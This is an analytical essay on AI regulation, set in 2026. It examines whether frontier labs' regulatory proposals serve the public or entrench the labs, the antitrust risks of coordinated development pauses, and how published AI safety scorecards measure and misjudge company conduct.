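Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or its largest firms, shape rules to suit themselves. When Amodei published his June proposals, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. In September, experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be using their warnings to set the terms of their own oversight. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years.

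A rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still be good for the public. When inspectors close a dirty restaurant, its clean competitor gains, but so do diners. Regulatory capture is a worry when a rule benefits the company more than the public. An outsider can ask whether the rule would bind the company that proposed it, whether it would cost competitors more, and whether the company still supported it once it was close to becoming law.

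Amodei's proposed waiting period would bind Anthropic, since it is four to six times as long as the company's voluntary one. It would also slow the company's research, because METR tentatively attributed most of that research's recent acceleration to help from AI.

Whether it would hurt competitors more depends on the alternative. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of a competitor and waits 60 days in each generation of models. If it waits alone, its lead shrinks to about one month after one generation and is gone after two. If the law makes both companies wait, the lead stays at three months. So the rule would slow Anthropic down while protecting its position against other American developers, and a sincere leader and a cynical one could both like that. Chinese developers would gain on all the American ones unless the Chinese developers accepted a similar rule.

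Mandatory testing, also in Amodei's package, is more open to the charge. If testing cost every developer $10 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 0.02% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion and 2% of one earning $500 million. New York's law applies only above $500 million, which protects the smallest firms but not a challenger just over that threshold. Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly says rules should spare small companies that aren't at the frontier. Companies trying to reach the frontier are the most likely to suffer.

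Nobody can yet say whether Anthropic will support a federal waiting period when one is close to passing, because no such bill exists. Its record on the state laws is encouraging, but those laws required little of it. According to Parekh, Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation for the new Congress in January. Anthropic could still support a strict bill without expecting to be bound by it if it expected Trump to veto it. Its lobbyists' detailed amendments would reveal more than its endorsement, particularly any that shortened the wait or exempted internal research.

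OpenAI's June framework does worse. Some large developers already submit models to CAISI voluntarily, so strengthening the agency would bind OpenAI much more tightly only if a bad test result could delay a release. If the framework's obligations can't start until others have met its unstated prerequisites, OpenAI could support it for years without having to do anything. The extra cost would fall mainly on developers that don't yet work with the agency, and the largest companies could most easily afford it.

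OpenAI's framework hasn't come close to passing either. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president was funding a network that opposed legislators who wrote binding state rules. This doesn't prove that the framework was a diversion, since OpenAI might want national rules just because they are simpler. It could show that this is its reason by backing a federal bill with real penalties and accepting state laws until the bill passed.

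Companies also have a newer commercial reason to want legislation. In mid-2026 the Trump administration was restricting individual models with few published rules, and Anthropic had two models suspended for several weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, reports that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling his improvised controls worse than anything President Biden had proposed. Under such controls, even a company with no fear of AI would prefer a law with a clear procedure. Amodei's principles include a clear procedure, to prevent what he calls arbitrary and secretive decisions. Asking for one is sensible, but it is weak evidence of concern about safety. His proposal that the government should be able to stop training runs is stronger evidence, because a law could set clear procedures without that power.

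### Why competitors may not be allowed to agree

Companies that want to slow down together face a legal problem as well as a strategic one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, America's main competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits for competition against the harms, an approach called the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. Felstead, a specialist in competition law and AI, points out that a joint pause has this form, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell their products.

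The risk depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers pause work on similar models, and all of them resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead discusses three versions:

- If each company decides for itself, under public pressure, there is little legal risk, because nobody has agreed to anything.
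- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test would still limit another's output.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, a court might condemn it outright.

Notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause credible to the other companies. They would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

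Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI companies, because the danger is catastrophic and falls on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would have to expect years of litigation and triple damages. If ten million subscribers each showed a loss of $10, the damages would be $300 million.

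The threat is real, as the antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI shows. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the four subscribers who filed it on 18 September claim the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on 12 September. They cite the July petition as an early sign of the agreement. A few replies on social media fall far short of a cartel, but OpenAI has since told reporters that it talked to companies including Anthropic and Google about pausing, which may be more useful to the plaintiffs.

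Amodei had written that coordination on pace would need a government waiver, while Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. By "moat-digging", the administration meant that the companies wanted protection from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and argue that safety talks can go ahead without an exemption.

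The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, doubts the companies' sincerity because they are asking for more regulation and for antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, because someone who wants the industry to slow down can reasonably ask for a law that slows everyone and, until it passes, for permission to agree on a slowdown. Ferguson would have a stronger argument if he objected to the breadth of the exemption. Companies need very little protection to agree on when to halt a training run, and the exemption need not cover discussions of prices or customers. If they turned down a narrow exemption that let officials attend the meetings, his suspicion would seem much more justified.

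### Whether the law excuses inaction

Competition law gives companies a good reason not to sign a pact, but it doesn't stop them from acting alone. Even the subscribers suing them don't object to a company slowing its own development. Anthropic could extend its wait from 14 days to 60 without breaking the Sherman Act. It hasn't done so because it fears falling behind, which may be a fair reason.

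The law also doesn't prevent companies from seeking legislation. Felstead calls a statute the cleanest solution, because developers that stop when the law requires it aren't conspiring with anyone. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon, and companies can't be blamed for that if they have really tried to get one passed.

By this standard, Amodei's November proposal is better designed than OpenAI's. His would put the brake into law, which removes most of the antitrust problem. Altman and Brockman's shared limits give the government no role, as Parekh notes. A private agreement like that is the most likely to break competition law, so they would probably need legislation to carry out their plan safely, and their essay doesn't request any.

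## What company scorecards measure and miss

Few people have time to read every company's safety policy, test results and letters about legislation, so several organisations do this for them and publish scorecards that rate companies against a fixed list of indicators. Most of the scorers set out to measure something other than how seriously a company takes AI, so anyone who uses the grades to judge that needs to know how the scorers arrived at them.

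### The AI Safety Index

The best-known scorecard is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes about twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, standard tests of AI models and a survey that five of the companies answered. They organised it into one grading sheet per domain and sent these to seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger.

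The experts gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute then turned the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
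|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
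| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that matches or surpasses people. The institute gives OpenAI a C+ overall elsewhere in the report, but OpenAI's score is below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so the C is correct. The letter grades make small gaps look large. For example, xAI would have received a D- instead of an F with another 0.05 points.

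### Where the finding about rhetoric comes from

One of the institute's main findings is that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. None of the 37 indicators measures this gap. The experts inferred it mainly from two indicators in the information-sharing domain, one on how leaders talk about extreme risks and the other on how companies respond to proposed laws. The evidence for both, given in the report's appendix, varies in strength.

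The evidence about OpenAI is the strongest because it compares Altman's own statements on the same policy. In 2023 he urged senators to introduce licences and outside audits for AI. Two years later he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership. The experts also criticise OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53, but the appendix lists no public stance on that bill. It does mention a letter in which OpenAI asked California to align its rules with federal and international ones, which one could fairly interpret as opposition.

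At Google, the comparison is partly between different people. Hassabis has said that the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change, while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the biggest risk could be "missing out". Google DeepMind itself opposed SB 1047, a 2024 Californian safety bill. The appendix cites trade associations representing Google that opposed two later state bills, but this is weaker evidence because an association speaks for many companies.

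The case against xAI is mostly about its silence. Musk supported SB 1047 and told a jury this year that AI "could kill us all", but his company took no public position on the main state bills that followed SB 1047. That is disappointing from a company whose owner is so alarmed, but it doesn't contradict what he has said.

The institute describes the leaders' messages as "reassuring", which poorly describes what Musk told the jury. It also leaves Anthropic out of the finding, although the appendix similarly criticises the company for sharpening its public warnings while weakening its own commitments. Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, the highest grade any company got in any domain. The finding reasonably summarises the experts' views, but it isn't a measurement, and it is worth checking the appendix before relying on it.

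### Scoring the promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) left much less to the scorers' discretion. Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined them a year later. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked whether each company had met each one, accepting as evidence only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024.

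The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (One of the paper's tables gives 23%, because it awards Palantir full marks where the text gives it none.)

One indicator shows how the scoring works. The companies had promised to empower their "trust and safety teams", which deal with the misuse of products. The researchers turned this into two conditions:

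1. The company says that it has such a team.
2. Its documents indicate that the team has adequate resources, or the authority to deal with risks.

Anthropic had written that speeding up safety work was a key goal for the whole company, but it scored 0 because the researchers found nothing about the powers of its trust and safety team. Amazon also scored 0 because it described training its employees in fairness and privacy but not the team's powers. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, scored 1. The published reasons were that safety assessments were part of the process before a launch and that teams could use a full range of tools to block malicious users.

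Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points. Anthropic scored 80% overall, so it might have matched OpenAI's score by adding a paragraph to its website describing the team's authority, without changing anything inside the company.

Companies earned other points even more easily. Four indicators concern watermarks and similar ways of identifying AI-generated sounds and images. Anthropic's models produced neither sounds nor images, so Wang and colleagues gave it all four points by default. Without those indicators it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77%, about the same as Google. Meta earned a child-protection point for its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers credited helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against those steps. The Safety Index experts,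 who could consider a company's whole record, marked Meta down over children's safety and cited a $375 million jury finding.

### Scoring safety frameworks and transparency

In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI compared the safety frameworks of 12 companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

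Some of the gaps were basic. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks on every criterion. Companies therefore can't claim that a better framework is impossible to write. But a company could reach 54% largely by copying its competitors' best clauses, which would take its lawyers a few weeks. Following those clauses might cost billions, and the researchers warn that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. Anthropic's score of 34% went out of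 date within about two months, when the company replaced the policy they had scored.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 developers on how much they disclose. Its 100 indicators cover the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and its use in society, but they do not assess how dangerous AI is. The average score fell from 58 points to 41 in a year, though it was four points higher than in 2023. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

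The fall happened partly because the researchers made several indicators more demanding and added four companies that all finished in the bottom half. It is good evidence that developers aren't keeping up with what the researchers think the public should know, but weaker evidence that they are publishing less than before.

### Why different companies come first

| Scorecard | What the scorers looked at | First | Last |
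|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) | Documents, tests, news reports and a survey | Anthropic, C+ | Mistral, F |
| White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | What companies published about themselves | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |
| Safety frameworks (Stelling and colleagues) | The text of the frameworks | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
| Transparency index (Stanford CRFM) | Disclosures about each company's main model | IBM, 95 out of 100 | Mistral, Midjourney and xAI, average 15 |

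IBM leads only on transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives it 95, the highest score so far. The others in the top group are Writer and AI21 Labs, two smaller companies that, like IBM, aren't at the frontier. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are in a middle group that averages 36. IBM probably gives away less than they would by describing how it trains its models, because few frontier developers want to copy IBM's models. Someone who wants AI to slow down might even prefer frontier companies to keep their training methods secret. A company can also explain in detail how it built a model and still have no plan for controlling it. DeepSeek is in the middle group too, although it came eighth out of nine in the Safety Index.

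OpenAI's lead over Anthropic on the White House commitments comes from the eighth commitment, which was to use AI against society's greatest challenges and to educate workers and citizens about AI. OpenAI scored two out of three and Anthropic scored zero, partly because Anthropic's courses taught people to use Claude and weren't aimed at students or workers in general. Without the eighth commitment, Anthropic would have scored 89% and OpenAI 85%. Whether to include it depends on what one wants to measure. Education has little to do with preventing a catastrophe, but it matters for sharing the benefits of AI, and both companies promised it.

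The scorecards also apply different tests. Wang and colleagues tested consistency with promises made to the White House, so they didn't score Mistral, which had made none. The Safety Index mostly tests adequacy, so its grades depend partly on how great the experts think the danger is.

Scorecards that agree may not be independent. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used some of SaferAI's evidence, so Anthropic's first place in both framework rankings is closer to one result than two independent ones. The White House study borrowed its method from the transparency index, and two of its authors had worked on earlier editions of that index.

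### What a zero means

All four scorecards depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. Wang and colleagues gave a company zero for a commitment if they found no evidence that the company had kept it, although only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company might have excellent defences against theft by its own staff but keep them secret because describing them would help thieves. The Future of Life Institute admits that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

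Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all companies have a good programme against insider theft, and that only 30% of those companies, and no others, publish evidence of one. Of every 100 companies, 15 would publish evidence and score 1, and the other 85 would score 0. But 35 of those 85 would have a good programme, so a zero should lower an observer's confidence that a company has one only from 50% to 41%.

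Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on the commitment that covers rewards for outsiders who find faults in their models. These zeros are much more informative than the ones for security. Companies have a strong reason to advertise such rewards, because a reward nobody knows about attracts no reports. If a search finds no such scheme, there probably isn't one.

Candour can even count against a company. OpenAI was the only one to tell the Future of Life Institute when outside testing took place relative to its own use of a model. It said that testers had finished only after a period of "broad internal use", and the institute now recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of such use earlier. That is good advice, and OpenAI still shared the top grade for risk assessment. But competitors that may do the same thing avoided this criticism because they didn't disclose the timing of their tests.

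### How a company can raise its grade

On its website, the Future of Life Institute lists ways for companies to improve their scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of these, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, mostly require paperwork, but others, such as restoring Anthropic's promise to pause, would take a great deal of effort.

The scores for whistleblowing policies depend partly on whether companies answered survey questions about them. The institute rated each policy on 29 points, such as whether staff can report anonymously. Google has no public whistleblowing policy of its own, but it gave details in its survey answers and scored 5.6 out of 10, almost the same as Anthropic's 5.7. Z.ai skipped those questions and scored zero, although Google's policy may well be better than Z.ai's anyway.

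Doing the paperwork may raise a company's score in the transparency index too. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports and six, including Anthropic, whose reports the researchers wrote. The top three companies all wrote their own reports, while the researchers wrote the reports for the bottom three. Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta also wrote their own but finished in the middle, so doing so didn't guarantee a high score. The pattern may instead arise because more open companies are more willing to write reports.

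The grades still have some value, because a written policy can help an employee who later needs it. But under Goodhart's law, they will become less informative if investors or regulators begin to reward high grades.

### Weights, graders and the institute's own campaign

The Safety Index counts Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms under military use, one of nine indicators in one of six domains. If the experts weighted the indicators within each domain equally, the whole military use indicator would determine 1/54, or 1.9%, of Anthropic's overall score. Whether a company answered the institute's survey is one of ten indicators in another domain, so it would count for almost as much, at 1/60, or 1.7%.

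The experts were free to use more sensible weights, and presumably did, but readers can't check because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A C might mean that every expert thought a company was mediocre, or that one gave it an A and another an F. Scorers often disagree even when they have yes-or-no questions and detailed criteria. In the White House study, two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and gave different answers for 117 of them, about a quarter. They resolved the differences by discussing them with their co-authors.

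The Safety Index's weights affect the leading companies' grades more than their order. If existential safety counted for half of the score and the other domains shared the rest equally, Anthropic's grade would fall from a C+ to a C, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still come first, second and third.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the same issues it grades companies on. One of its indicators rewards companies for answering its survey, and another rewards them for endorsing the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. An executive who takes AI's societal significance seriously might still refuse to sign that call, so the second indicator partly measures agreement with the institute.

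A rough comparison suggests that these two indicators did little to distort the grades. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while xAI and Alibaba Cloud did neither, yet all three got a D for information sharing. The choice of experts probably matters more, because people who have spent years warning about AI are likely to grade existential safety strictly. They may be right to be strict, but a company that rejects their view of the danger won't learn much from their grade.

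The Safety Index also relies heavily on voluntary documents. These are more common in the United States than in China, where companies respond more to binding rules and draft standards. The institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese regulation to correct for this. Even so, low grades for Chinese companies are harder to interpret than the F for Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments but never published the framework it promised.

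### Costly acts and better records

Nine of the ten indicators for information sharing reward companies for publishing, signing or saying something. All three leading companies got their best grades in information sharing and their worst in existential safety. This pattern is unsurprising, since controlling superhuman AI is harder than publishing documents about it, but it shows how much disclosure can raise an overall grade.

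Some disclosures can hurt the company that makes them, such as a prompt report of an embarrassing incident. A few indicators also track actions other than disclosure that require a sacrifice from the company, though scorers usually have to learn about those actions from documents. The table gives examples from three of the scorecards, along with records that would reveal more.

| Indicator | What it mainly tracks | A more revealing record |
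|---|---|---|
| Publishing the standing instructions given to a model (Safety Index) | Disclosure | Dated changes to the instructions, with reasons |
| Endorsing the superintelligence statement (Safety Index) | A statement | The company's lobbying on bills that would restrict superintelligence |
| Experiments on whether a model helps people to cause harm (Safety Index) | A costly act | Results, and whether the company had them before release |
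| Outside testing before release (Safety Index) | A costly act, if the results can delay a launch | Dates of first internal use, testing and release |
| Limits on military use (Safety Index) | A costly act, if a customer objects | Contracts refused or lost |
| Empowering trust and safety teams (White House study) | Disclosure about resources and authority | Requests for staff and chips, and how many executives granted |
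| A senior executive in charge of risk (SaferAI) | A written commitment | Decisions in which others overruled that executive |

The most demanding indicators don't always help rank companies. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the nine companies had run controlled experiments with people to find out whether its current flagship model would help them cause harm. This finding is useful for judging the industry, but it can't show which company is the most serious.

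Another approach is to test the models instead of reading about them. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that compares how models behave as autonomous agents. The differences are large, and models whose weights anyone can download do worst. A company can't improve these results by rewriting a policy, though it might train its models to pass the tests. But a model's good behaviour doesn't show whether the company would have delayed the launch if the model had behaved badly.

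Companies could keep a log of release decisions. For every model, including those never released, they could record the planned launch date, the safety test results, any objections from safety staff, the final decision and who made it. Scorers could then count how often bad results changed a launch, instead of relying on the delays that companies choose to announce. All the evidence in the latest Safety Index predates OpenAI's pause in August and its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. A log would include both decisions alongside the launches that went ahead.

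Companies would object that a public log would reveal their plans to competitors. They could give the full log to the evaluators who already work inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and have them publish only the totals. Scorers could also mark missing evidence as "unknown" instead of counting it as failure, and report a range. In the White House study, OpenAI would then score between 83% and 100%, and it could narrow that range only by showing what it had done.
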